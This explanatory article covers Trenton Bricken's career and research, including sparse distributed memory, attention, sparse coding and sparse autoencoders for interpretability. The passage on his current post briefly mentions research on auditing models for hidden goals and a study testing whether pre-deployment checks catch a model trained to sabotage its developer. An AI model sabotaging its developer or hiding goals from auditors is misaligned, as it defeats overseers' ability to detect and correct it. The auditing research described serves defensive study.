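# Trenton Bricken's move from computational neuroscience to AI interpretability

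## How Trenton Bricken came to work at Anthropic

Trenton Bricken is an AI researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He began a doctorate at Harvard in 2020, planning to apply machine learning to proteins, but within months he switched to theories of memory in the brain. He joined Anthropic in January 2023 to study what goes on inside language models, and has since moved to a team that checks new models for dangerous behaviour.

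An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that loosely resemble neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A network's activity is sparse when only a small share of its units is active at any time. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), Bricken gives the example of a brain that uses 10 neurons out of 10,000 to encode an image of a lion.

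Claude and other large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other words in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each word separately. Both blocks add their results to a running list of numbers that passes through the layers. In *How LLMs actually think*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Bricken compared this to a boat going down a river, with the blocks as side streams where it can pick up passengers.

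Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likens its rise to psychology's move from behaviourism, which treated the mind as a black box, to cognitive neuroscience. Engineers can read every weight and activation in a model they have built and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares the work to gardening, since you can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. This is a serious gap for safety, because a developer who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell an honest answer from one that merely pleases the user.

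### School, Duke and proteins

In his final year at Eton, Bricken and a friend read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence. Bricken writes that it "first sparked my interest in neuroscience, AI, and the foundations of intelligence". If his interest in brains and AI dates from school, then his later "switch" from protein work was closer to a return to that earlier interest.

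At Duke University, from 2016 to 2020, Bricken designed his own major, "Minds and Machines: Biological and Artificial Intelligence", which combined computer science, neuroscience, statistics and biology. He told Patel he did this partly because he disliked some of the prerequisites and wanted to take four or five subjects at once. Professor Robert Thompson met him every week in his second year to discuss papers on intelligence and brain development, then sponsored the major. Professor David Banks read a deep learning textbook with him as an independent study. Outside his courses, Bricken co-founded a ten-week introduction to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and his personal website still mentions both the movement and global catastrophic risks. He barely brings this up when he explains how he got to Anthropic, but it probably made it easier for him to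 picture working at a company with a safety mission.

A Robertson scholarship paid for all four years of Bricken's undergraduate degree, including summers. He thinks that without it he would have chased money and "tokens of prestige", and would probably never have heard of his later doctoral research or qualified for it. The scholarship let him spend the summer of 2019 at Harvard Medical School, a position he got by cold-emailing the biologist Debora Marks. Before then, he had begun to suspect that science was for boring questions. In Marks's lab he worked on altering proteins from organisms that survive extreme conditions so the proteins would work in humans, finding viral genes that suppress the immune system, and, as a side project, growing giant insects.

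He stayed with the lab through his last year at Duke and wrote his senior thesis on generating new proteins with neural networks. Before that, he spent a year using machine learning to design guides for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and in the spring and summer of 2020 he helped a group at MIT design COVID vaccines. He therefore had two years of relevant experience when Harvard admitted him to its doctoral programme in systems biology to do machine learning for protein design.

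### A doctorate without an adviser

Bricken dropped the plan almost at once. In the autumn of 2020 he was trying to connect a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to a theory of the brain by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The results were only "somewhat interesting", and he moved on to sparse distributed memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. This became his final project for a class with the theorist Cengiz Pehlevan in his first semester, and then a paper arguing that attention in transformers closely approximates Kanerva's model. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in December 2021.

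To make time for it, he cancelled a rotation, one of the trial periods in labs that first-year students usually use to find an adviser. He told Patel that he had no adviser at the time and was off in computational neuroscience "with no business there at all". The programme tolerated this. Andrew Murray, a professor there, had told the new students that he did not care what they did so long as it was the best research they could do, and Bricken took him literally.

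Bricken writes that he had several lines of research he wanted to follow but no lab to follow them in, and that he was "honestly considering dropping out" to look for one at another university. Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Boston Children's Hospital, took him in and told him to be as ambitious as possible. In his thesis, Bricken puts the publication of the memory paper before he joined Kreiman's lab. But according to his CV, he joined in July 2021, five months before the conference, so he seems to have been without a lab for roughly his first year.

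### The meeting with Tristan Hume

Bricken's next project was a brain-inspired study of sparse activity in artificial networks. At a conference, he joined a small group who were chatting and mentioned the project. One of them happened to be Tristan Hume of Anthropic. The company was then trying out a design called SoLU, which makes the activations across a layer very sparse in the hope of making individual neurons easier to interpret. The two projects were similar, Bricken told Patel, and he began sending Hume drafts. Hume liked them, and Bricken became Hume's resident, a position that later turned into a permanent job.

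In the meantime he moved to Berkeley, where he was a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience from September 2022 to January 2023. He worked there with Kanerva and with Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding, which Anthropic's interpretability team would soon apply to language models. He started at Anthropic in January 2023. To take the residency, he turned down a National Science Foundation fellowship that offered three years of funding. Bricken concedes that the choice was not best for Kreiman's lab, and credits Kreiman with supporting him anyway.

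Bricken calls his story "very serendipitous". Patel was sceptical, and remarked that people tend to attribute their own careers to chance while seeing everyone else's as inevitable. Bricken replied that he would probably have applied to Anthropic eventually, but would have waited at least another year. If that is right, the chance meeting affected when he joined more than whether he did. The timing could still have mattered a lot. The interpretability team had five people when he joined, and its paper applying sparse coding to a small language model came out that October, so he would have missed most of that work if he had applied a year later.

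The meeting was only partly luck. Douglas, the other guest on the podcast, pointed out that going to conferences makes luck more likely, and Bricken had something relevant to talk about and drafts to send afterwards. He also had to pass the standard interviews. Bricken mildly defended them, saying that some candidates seem great and then turn out to be unable to code. He added that interviews yield only so much information and that Anthropic takes references very seriously. In *Join the team*, its advice to applicants, the company also asks for direct evidence of ability, such as independent research, an insightful blog post or open-source software. Bricken's unpublished paper, on a problem the team was already working on, was very direct evidence of this kind.

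Bricken told Patel that he had been "very privileged to have a really nice safety net", which let him take lots of risks, and he thanks his parents in similar words in his thesis. He never ties money or family to a particular decision, but they probably mattered most during the year without an adviser and when he turned down the fellowship. He deserves credit for both choices, but they would have been much riskier for a student with debts or relatives to support.

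### What he thinks he added

Patel asked how Bricken could already have made an important contribution after "a year and a half" in the field. When they spoke, in March 2024, it had actually been fourteen months since Bricken started. Bricken first credited luck, then said the team already had many ideas and needed people to carry them out. He said his biggest contribution had been careful, thorough but quick investigation.

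In practice this meant running an experiment, guessing why it was failing, looking inside the model to see what it had learned, and trying something else. A lot of the work was engineering. This account is modest, and it fits the author list of the October 2023 paper, where Bricken is first of 24 authors but shares the label "core contributor" with four others.

He draws most of his career advice from this way of working. He says he doesn't get blocked very often. If his code fails because of a fault in another part of the codebase, he fixes that part, or at least hacks together something that will give him results. He has seen other people stop there and ask for help, and he doesn't consider the fault a good enough excuse for stopping.

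He applies the same attitude to institutions. He likes the line "The system is not your friend", meaning that a university or an employer isn't looking out for you, though it isn't hostile either, so you have to decide for yourself what you want and then pursue it. He is also ready to change course, an approach he calls "strong ideas loosely held". He remembers a friend telling him that people can become world-class at something surprisingly fast because most others aren't trying very hard.

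Cancelling a rotation is riskier than stubbornly trying to fix a problem in a codebase, where a bad hack wastes an afternoon. Bricken himself mentions his safety net alongside his headstrongness.

### Sholto Douglas's route

Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini models when the podcast came out, had no doctorate and no background in neuroscience. He studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, and became a consultant at McKinsey. He told Patel that he did his own research from ten at night until two in the morning, and for six to eight hours a day at weekends. An essay by the writer Gwern convinced him that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models, and Google gave him a grant of computing time to try. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed the questions Douglas was posting online and wondered who he was. Google hired him, as Douglas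 later understood it, partly as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic outsider with some of its best engineers. He and Bricken were each already working, unasked, on a problem that occupied someone inside a lab, and that person took the time to look at their work. Both also say they push through obstacles that stop others. This is weaker evidence of what got them hired, since Patel was interviewing two friends who had succeeded, and people who pushed just as hard but never heard back are unlikely to be interviewed.

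### His present post

For a while Bricken described his doctorate as paused. He finished it in March 2025, with the October 2023 Anthropic paper as the last of its four main chapters. He and Douglas returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast that year for the episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. By then Douglas had also moved to Anthropic, and Bricken was still working on interpretability.

He has since changed teams. As of late November 2026, his profiles on the websites of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, list him on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, "enabling Claude to automatically audit and detect misalignment". The two profiles are worded almost identically, so they probably draw on one biography that he supplied. Dated evidence also supports the change. In January 2026 he co-authored *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*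 with Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), which tested whether Anthropic's checks would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. Anthropic also listed him as a potential mentor for the research fellows starting in May and July 2026.

Bricken's work probably changed less than his change of team suggests. Alignment auditing means examining a trained model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, and one way to do this is to look inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 project on automated auditors, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, was a collaboration between the Alignment Science and Interpretability teams. Bricken still lists interpretability among his interests.

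## How transformer attention resembles a model of memory in the brain

Kanerva designed sparse distributed memory (SDM) to solve the best-match problem, which is to quickly find, in a large store of memories, the one closest to an imperfect cue. He wanted a solution that real neurons could carry out, so each connection in the model either always excites or always inhibits. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) argue in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* that a transformer's attention blocks do almost the same calculation. If they are right, engineers may have found by accident a method that brains already use.

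### Writing and reading memories

A memory in SDM has two parts, both strings of bits. The address represents the memory itself, and the pointer is what the memory should return. If the pointer is a copy of the address, SDM can clean up a noisy cue, such as a familiar face in bad light. If the pointer is the address of a different memory, SDM can store a sequence, with A leading to B and B to C.

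The neurons also have addresses, scattered at random among all the possible strings. They are "sparse" because they occupy only a tiny share of those strings. The distance between two addresses is the number of positions in which they differ, called the Hamming distance.

To write a memory, SDM finds every neuron within distance d of the memory's address and adds the memory's pointer to what each of those neurons already holds. A neuron therefore ends up with many pointers added together, or superposed. To read, SDM finds every neuron within d of a query, averages their contents, and rounds each position to 0 or 1 by majority.

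A memory close to the query will have written its pointer to many of the neurons that the query reads, so that pointer counts for more in the average. Its weight is the number of neurons within d of both the memory and the query. If there is a neuron at every possible address, this overlap is easy to count. Suppose the addresses have n bits, and the memory and the query differ in D of them. Take a neuron that departs from both in z of the bits where they agree, and departs from the memory in j of the bits where they differ. It is z + j away from the memory and z + D − j away from the query. The overlap is the number of neurons for which neither distance exceeds d:

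overlap(D) = Σ C(n − D, z) × C(D, j), over all z and j with z + max(j, D − j) ≤ d

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10-bit addresses and d = 3, a memory one bit from the query has an overlap of 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 neurons. The overlap is 50 at distance 3 and 20 at distance 5. This roughly exponential decline links SDM to attention.

### The match with attention

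Attention works with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of strings of bits. For the word it is processing, an attention block computes a query vector q. For each word it can look at, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·q)

The dot product kᵢ·q measures how well a key matches the query. Softmax takes exponentials and divides them by their total. The coefficient β controls how much the best matches dominate. Keys correspond to SDM's addresses, and values to its pointers.

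The two calculations agree under two conditions. First, queries and keys must have length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Bricken and Pehlevan assume that bit strings can be mapped to such vectors with the Hamming distance approximately equal to (n/2) × (1 − cosine). An overlap that shrinks like exp(−c × distance) then becomes a constant times exp((cn/2) × cosine), and the constant cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to 1. Second, β must equal cn/2 to match the rate at which the overlap shrinks.

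In the 10-bit example, the overlap falls from 92 to 20 over four bits. This makes c equal to ln(92/20)/4, or 0.3815, and β five times that, or 1.91. With three memories in store, the weights come out as follows:

| Distance from query | Overlap | SDM weight | Cosine | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 57% | 0.8 | 59% |
| 3 | 50 | 31% | 0.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 20 | 12% | 0 | 13% |

The SDM and softmax weights no longer match at larger distances. There is no overlap beyond a distance of 2d, so a fourth memory at distance 7 would get no weight from SDM but about 6% from softmax. This difference matters much less with the 64-dimensional vectors common in transformers, because the weights are already close to zero where the overlap ends.

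Bricken and Pehlevan checked the approximation by simulating eight variants of SDM and attention. They stored 1,024 random patterns, corrupted the queries by increasing amounts and tested whether each variant recovered the original. The variants gave very similar results. All did much worse on raw images of digits and objects, which resemble one another far more than random patterns do, until the researchers trained a projection that spread the images out.

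### Evidence from trained models

Attention can imitate many versions of SDM well with some value of β, so a more informative test is whether trained transformers end up with values that would make a good memory. Bricken and Pehlevan calculated the best radius for three goals, using 64 dimensions and up to 1,024 stored patterns. A radius of 5 stores the most memories, 11 gives the most reliable recall from a clean query, and 15 tolerates the most noise in the query. A larger radius corresponds to a smaller β.

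They compared these with the translation models in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020). These models scale queries and keys to length 1 and learn β during training, so they meet the first condition exactly. The learned β values ran from 10 to 25, within the range implied by the three radii and closest to the setting that best handles noise.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Henry and colleagues started β at log₂(L² − L), where L is close to the length of the longest sentences in their training data. This gives values between 12.3 and 12.6 for their five language pairs, so β was already inside the range before training. The range is also wide. The memory-optimal radius alone corresponds to a β of 35.5. All three radii also assume random patterns, but the vectors in a trained transformer are not random.

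The evidence from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is less direct. An ordinary transformer fixes β at 1/√n, or 0.125 for 64 dimensions, and makes its attention sharper by using vectors of larger magnitude. Bricken and Pehlevan ran eight texts through two sizes of GPT-2 and took the largest input to the softmax in each attention head as its "effective" β. Almost all of these values were between 3 and 12, mostly below the range from the translation models. They argue that these are lower bounds because the texts probably don't contain a perfect match for any head's query. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove with this test. In his web summary, also called *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken describes the answer for trained models as "a weak yes!", which seems about right.

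### Query-key normalization

Henry and colleagues published Query-Key Norm, the technique of scaling queries and keys to length 1, in October 2020, the same autumn that Bricken started his class project. Bricken and Pehlevan also write that "SDM predicted Query-Key Norm", though they acknowledge in an appendix that the idea "was already tested". SDM gives a reason for the technique but did not predict it in the usual sense, since other people had already found it without SDM.

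Henry and colleagues fixed the lengths of vectors to stop a few large dot products from dominating the softmax, a reason unrelated to memory. They were building on Nguyen and Salazar (2019), who had tried other ways of fixing vector lengths in *Transformers without Tears*. The new method raised translation scores by an average of 0.928 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

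SDM also implies that value vectors should have length 1. Bricken and Pehlevan trained one GPT-2 model with normalized values and one without, and the two performed almost identically. They also warned that attention weights, which researchers often use to measure which words matter, can be misleading because they leave out the length of the value vectors. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a word with a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 1.

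Query-key normalization has since become common. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call it "widely adopted" in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, citing OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. *SwiftQK* (2026) traces it to ViT-22B, a large image model whose developers used it to keep attention scores stable. Most current models use a variant called RMSNorm, which fixes the length at a constant other than 1 and rescales each dimension by a learned amount. The small language model in *IMU-1* (2026) has a single learned multiplier, which is closer to SDM's β.

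This popularity is not good evidence for SDM, because developers adopted the technique to make training stable, and SDM has little bearing on that. There is also some evidence against the idea that attention works best when it resembles SDM. Tao and colleagues took small trained models and shuffled the lengths of the keys among different words. The prediction error of a standard transformer rose by 0.188, while that of a model with query-key normalization barely changed. Standard attention was therefore using information in the lengths, which normalization removes. Their alternative keeps that information in another form, and it had a lower error than both at every size tested, up to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, normalization was no better than standard attention, with an error of 2.90 against 2.89.

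### The cerebellum

SDM's claim to be a model of the brain rests on the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the head. Bricken told Patel that Kanerva wrote down his equations first and realised a few years later that, drawn as a circuit, they look identical to the core cerebellar circuit. Bricken and Pehlevan match the parts like this:

| Part of the cerebellum | Job in SDM |
|---|---|
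| Mossy fibres | Carry the query, or the address of a new memory, to the granule cells |
| Granule cells | Act as SDM's neurons, each firing if the input is within d of its address |
| Parallel fibres, the long outputs of granule cells | Store pointers in their connections to thousands of Purkinje cells |
| Climbing fibres | Write a pointer by changing those connections when they fire together with granule cells |
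| Purkinje cells | Add up the stored contents and decide by a threshold whether each output bit is 0 or 1 |

The fruit fly's mushroom body has a very similar layout to the cerebellum. Its Kenyon cells act like granule cells, its dopaminergic neurons like climbing fibres, and its output neurons like Purkinje cells.

The mapping does not explain well what the mossy and climbing fibres carry, where the Purkinje cells send their results, or how the two sets of inputs arrive closely enough in time to change a connection. Purkinje cells can also store the time intervals that go with a memory, which SDM does not account for. Real granule cells have only a few inputs, whereas Kanerva's original neurons compare whole addresses. Later researchers have proposed fixes for this mismatch and have found roles for at least two of the three kinds of inhibitory cell that the original model left out.

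The close match with 64-dimensional attention assumes a neuron at each of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses. That is some 250 million times the number in the human cerebellum, which Bricken and Pehlevan put at about 72 billion, and they call this setting "biologically implausible." Kanerva's own version has a million neurons and 1,000-bit addresses. The overlap still falls roughly exponentially there, but each weight is much less precise because it counts only the few neurons that happen to lie in the overlap.

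The cerebellum is best known for fine motor control, which has no obvious connection to language models. Bricken thinks researchers have focused on movement because it is easy to observe. He told Patel that the cerebellum is active in almost every brain-imaging study, including one in which people predicted the next word, and that damage to it makes autism more likely. This is decent evidence that the cerebellum contributes to more than movement. It is little help in judging whether the cerebellum does so by anything like attention, since a brain scan locates activity without showing what the neurons are computing.

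### The rival account from Hopfield networks

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) connected attention to another memory model, the Hopfield network, more than a year before Bricken and Pehlevan connected it to SDM. Bricken and Pehlevan cite that result as one motivation for their work.

A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a noisy pattern, it updates its state step by step to lower the energy, ideally settling on a nearby stored pattern. The number of patterns the original 1982 design could store grew only in proportion to its size. Modern Hopfield networks use different energy functions and can store far more, often exponentially many. Ramsauer and colleagues derived an update rule for a modern network with continuous values and showed that it is the attention formula when the scaling parameter β is set to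 1/√n. As *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) points out, the rule alone corresponds to a single attention head without learned projections, which Ramsauer and colleagues add as separate steps.

The modern Hopfield network is a stronger account of the attention formula than Sparse Distributed Memory (SDM). It matches the formula exactly, while SDM only approximates it. It also doesn't require vectors of length 1, and its energy function makes it possible to prove that the memory converges. SDM has the closer connection to biology. Classical Hopfield networks require the connections between two neurons to be equally strong in both directions, which is implausible in a brain, and modern ones have not been mapped onto real cells in comparable detail. Bricken and Pehlevan also show that the original Hopfield network is a special case of SDM in which each pattern is written to its own neuron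 and the query reads from all of them.

The two accounts are compatible, and later work has connected them more closely. Dmitry Krotov, who helped develop modern Hopfield networks, co-authored Bricken's next SDM paper, which describes SDM as closely related to a modern Hopfield network limited to one update. Researchers also continue to develop new Hopfield designs. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), for example, combines these networks with a continuous form of attention to save memory.

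### Is most intelligence association?

Bricken went further on the podcast, telling Patel that his "hot take" is that "most intelligence is pattern matching", and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a lot of it. In his account, the hierarchy begins with simple associations between objects and chains them into abstract ones, such as everything a wedding ring stands for.

Patel objected that Sherlock Holmes gets from a tattoo to a culprit by a series of deductions rather than simply by association. Bricken answered that these deductions are higher-level associations, and that Holmes would also need a very long working memory that he could keep querying as his theory developed. He added that after the first layer of a transformer, every query combines information from earlier words. Later lookups can therefore depend on the results of earlier ones, which is at least the right kind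 of structure for working through a problem in steps.

The 2021 paper supports the smallest part of this, that one attention step resembles one lookup in an associative memory. It also explains how SDM can run through a stored sequence such as the alphabet. It cites an experiment in which other researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks with a fixed set of learned keys and values and got equally good performance, which suggests that these blocks work as a long-term memory.

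The paper does not show how a stack of such memories comes to reason. In SDM, the addresses and pointers are known before anything is written, but the upper layers of a transformer have to learn their own. Bricken and Pehlevan list this as an important difference that "remains to be reconciled". Patel's objection applies here, because much of Holmes's skill is in seeing that the tattoo matters and knowing what to look for next, and SDM takes both the representation and the query as given. The claim is also hard to test, because if any deduction counts as a higher-level association, no example of reasoning could count against it.

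### A network that forgets less

Bricken's second SDM paper, *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023), makes a narrower, more easily tested claim. When a neural network learns a new task, training often overwrites the weights it needed for old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bricken and his colleagues rebuilt a simple feed-forward network to resemble SDM and the cerebellum, to see whether it would forget less.

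The main change is that only the k most active neurons stay on for any input, with k usually set to 10. This imitates the cerebellum's inhibitory cells and means that a new task mostly changes the few neurons that respond to it. The researchers also fixed the length of inputs and weights at 1, allowed only positive weights, and removed the constant "bias" that networks usually add to each neuron's input. Without these limits on length and bias, the same few neurons are the most active for every input, and each new task overwrites them.

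When only a few neurons can fire at a time, many never fire at all and so never learn. The researchers based their solution on brain development, in which the chemical GABA inhibits mature neurons but excites newly formed ones. They began training with every neuron active and gradually reduced the number to k. They also had to stop using momentum, a standard training method that keeps adjusting weights in the direction of recent updates, because it kept changing neurons that had stopped firing.

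They tested the network on Split CIFAR10, which divides a set of small images in ten classes into five pairs. The network learns one pair at a time and must then choose among all ten classes. It did not see raw pixels. Another network, already trained on a different set of images and then frozen, turned each picture into 256 numbers. The final accuracies, with 10,000 neurons, were:

| Method | Accuracy |
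|---|---|
| Standard network | 21% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 44% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | 65% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 67% |
| SDM network | 71% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| SDM network with EWC | 86% |
| Training on all ten classes at once | 93% |

The standard network did about as well as one that remembers only the last two classes. EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses all penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so they require information about when one task ends and the next begins. The SDM network beat all three without this information, though its lead over the best was only four points.

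FlyModel is another group's model of the fruit fly's mushroom body. Bricken and colleagues point out that it implements a form of SDM, although its designers didn't know this. FlyModel clearly outperformed their network at this size, which supports SDM as a theory more than it supports the particular network they built. With 1,000 neurons, the two tied at 70%. The SDM network has the advantage of working in combination with EWC, which gave the best result of all.

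Bricken and colleagues say that every component they took from biology is necessary. Their tests on a 1,000-neuron version, which reached 63% accuracy, support this for most of the components. Accuracy dropped to 20% without the fixed lengths or with a bias added, and to 35% without the gradual reduction in active neurons. Allowing negative weights lowered it only to 57%, so banning them seems to help but not to be essential.

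The biggest limitation is that the method depends on a frozen network to prepare the images. When the researchers trained SDM layers together with the image-processing layers, many neurons died and the network no longer learned continually. They suspect this happened because the representations reaching the SDM neurons kept changing. As in the 2021 paper, SDM works well when it is given good addresses, but less well when the network must learn them during training.

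## From sparse activity in the brain to sparse autoencoders

Bricken's thesis gives an estimate that 15% of the brain's neurons are firing at any moment. A popular explanation, which he also gives, is that sparse activity saves energy, since the electrical pulses that neurons send use about a fifth of the brain's supply. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen, who later hosted Bricken at Berkeley, and David Field found another reason to care about sparsity. They showed that a program that describes photographs with as few active units as possible develops units much like those in the visual cortex. About 25 years later, interpretability researchers applied a simplified version of this method to language models.

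### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field's method, sparse coding, builds each image from a dictionary, which is a large set of learned patterns. If the image is x, the patterns are dᵢ and their activations are aᵢ, the program looks for the dictionary and activations that minimise

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the weighted sum of patterns is from the image. The other term is a sparsity penalty. It pushes an activation toward zero equally hard however small the activation gets, so weak activations become exactly zero. A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate description. The patterns must have a fixed length. Otherwise the program could double every pattern and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

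The patterns learned from natural images resemble Gabor filters, small striped patches that pick out an edge at one position and angle. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in the same way. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections*, Thom, Rapp and Palm (2016) call such representations "biologically plausible" and say that sparseness reduces the effects of random noise because it rules out arbitrary combinations of signals. Bricken instead tested whether noise could produce sparseness.

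### Sparsity from noise

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), which became a chapter of the thesis, Bricken, Olshausen, Kreiman and Rylan Schaeffer trained networks with no sparsity penalty. They added random noise to each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR10 and trained a single layer of 10,000 hidden units to reconstruct the clean versions. The more noise they added, the fewer units were active.

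Their explanation starts from the squared error on one output value. Let r be the error without noise, and ξ the change that noise causes in the output. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

E[(r − ξ)²] = r² − 2r E[ξ] + E[ξ²]

Noise reaches the output through the hidden units. If ηⱼ is the change in unit j's activation and wⱼ is its output weight, the last term becomes

E[ξ²] = Σⱼ wⱼ² E[ηⱼ²] + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ E[ηⱼηₖ]

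Training has to keep the noise terms small, and this has three effects:

- Most units stay off. The hidden units use ReLU, a function that turns negative inputs into zero, so noise has no effect on a unit whose input is far below zero.
- Units that do switch on tend to do so by a wide margin, because noise near the threshold shifts a unit's average activation upwards. Larger weights alone would not widen the margin, since they would amplify the noise just as much.
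- Units specialise. Two active units with similar weights pass on the same noise, which adds to the paired term.

When trained on raw pixels with enough noise, many units became Gabor filters. Others had a centre-surround pattern, responding to a spot that differs from the area around it, as some cells in the retina do. The researchers compared these units with real neurons only by eye.

The networks stayed sparse after the noise stopped. In a small language model with three layers, training with strong noise left 2% of the units in the middle layer active, compared with 18% without it, and performance did not suffer noticeably. But in AlexNet, an older image network, the sparsity came from units that never fired, and accuracy on new images was about 62% instead of 82% even after the noise had stopped.

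Bricken and his co-authors suggest that brains may use sparse coding mainly to handle noise, with energy savings as a secondary benefit. Their experiments show that noise is enough to make some artificial networks sparse, but they fall far short of showing why brains are sparse. Noise also has the opposite effect in SDM and attention, where the best response to a noisier query is to average over more stored patterns.

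### Superposition

When Bricken met Hume, Anthropic was trying SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each unit's input by its softmax value across the layer, so strong units stay active and weak ones fade. Bricken suggested that noisy training might be another way to get interpretable neurons.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations that stands for something and affects what the network does.

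Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the correct values. If the first two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

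Vector symbolic architectures, a family of models that Kanerva helped develop, rely on the same principle. They represent each item by a long random vector and store a set of items by adding the vectors together. A separate operation, often multiplication, pairs items such as "colour" and "red". Addition works because long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. The sum of ten has a cosine of about 0.32 with each of its members, so comparing the sum with each known vector shows which ones it contains. The designer of such a model knows every vector in advance, whereas researchers studying a language model have to find them.

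Bricken told Patel that it was "almost given" that many things are in superposition in the vector that passes through a transformer's layers. But if superposition were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, making a network sparse enough should get rid of them. Anthropic even trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. SoLU had produced some readable neurons, including one for hexadecimal numbers and one for text in capitals, but apparently made others harder to interpret.

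Brian Chen, who ran these experiments, found a simple example that explains the failure. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model is certain of the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three. Its average loss, the prediction error that training minimises, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. This persuaded the team to leave the language model unchanged and look for its features after training.

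### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, then reconstructs the activations from them. Researchers first run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations x of one layer. The SAE then computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder weights Wₑ detect features, and the ReLU sets most of them to zero. The vector f lists how active each feature is. Each column of the decoder weights W_d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to f. The terms bₑ and b_d are learned constants. Training minimises

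‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

This is Olshausen and Field's objective, applied to a language model's activations instead of images. Sparse coding searches for the best combination separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes its answer in one pass.

Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly because they could train them on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the language model couldn't use. An SAE is built much like the model's feed-forward layers, so it should be about as good at recovering features as those layers are.

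Bricken had already trained a very similar network for the noise paper. Like the SAE, it had one wide layer of ReLU units and learned to reconstruct its input, which in some experiments was the output of another network. The SAE differed in that it had an explicit sparsity penalty and, more importantly, was applied to a language model.

### What Anthropic found in a small language model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward block had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from it, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

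Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated samples of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Claude wrote explanations of them, then used the explanations to predict which words each would make more likely. The team also trained a second model from a different random start to see whether the same features appeared.

| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
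| Claude's accuracy in predicting favoured words (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The human ratings show the clearest difference, but they come from one author, who scored 162 features and neurons. The tests of individual features are more convincing. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. Ablating the feature (switching it off) made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic after a list of numbers. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages.

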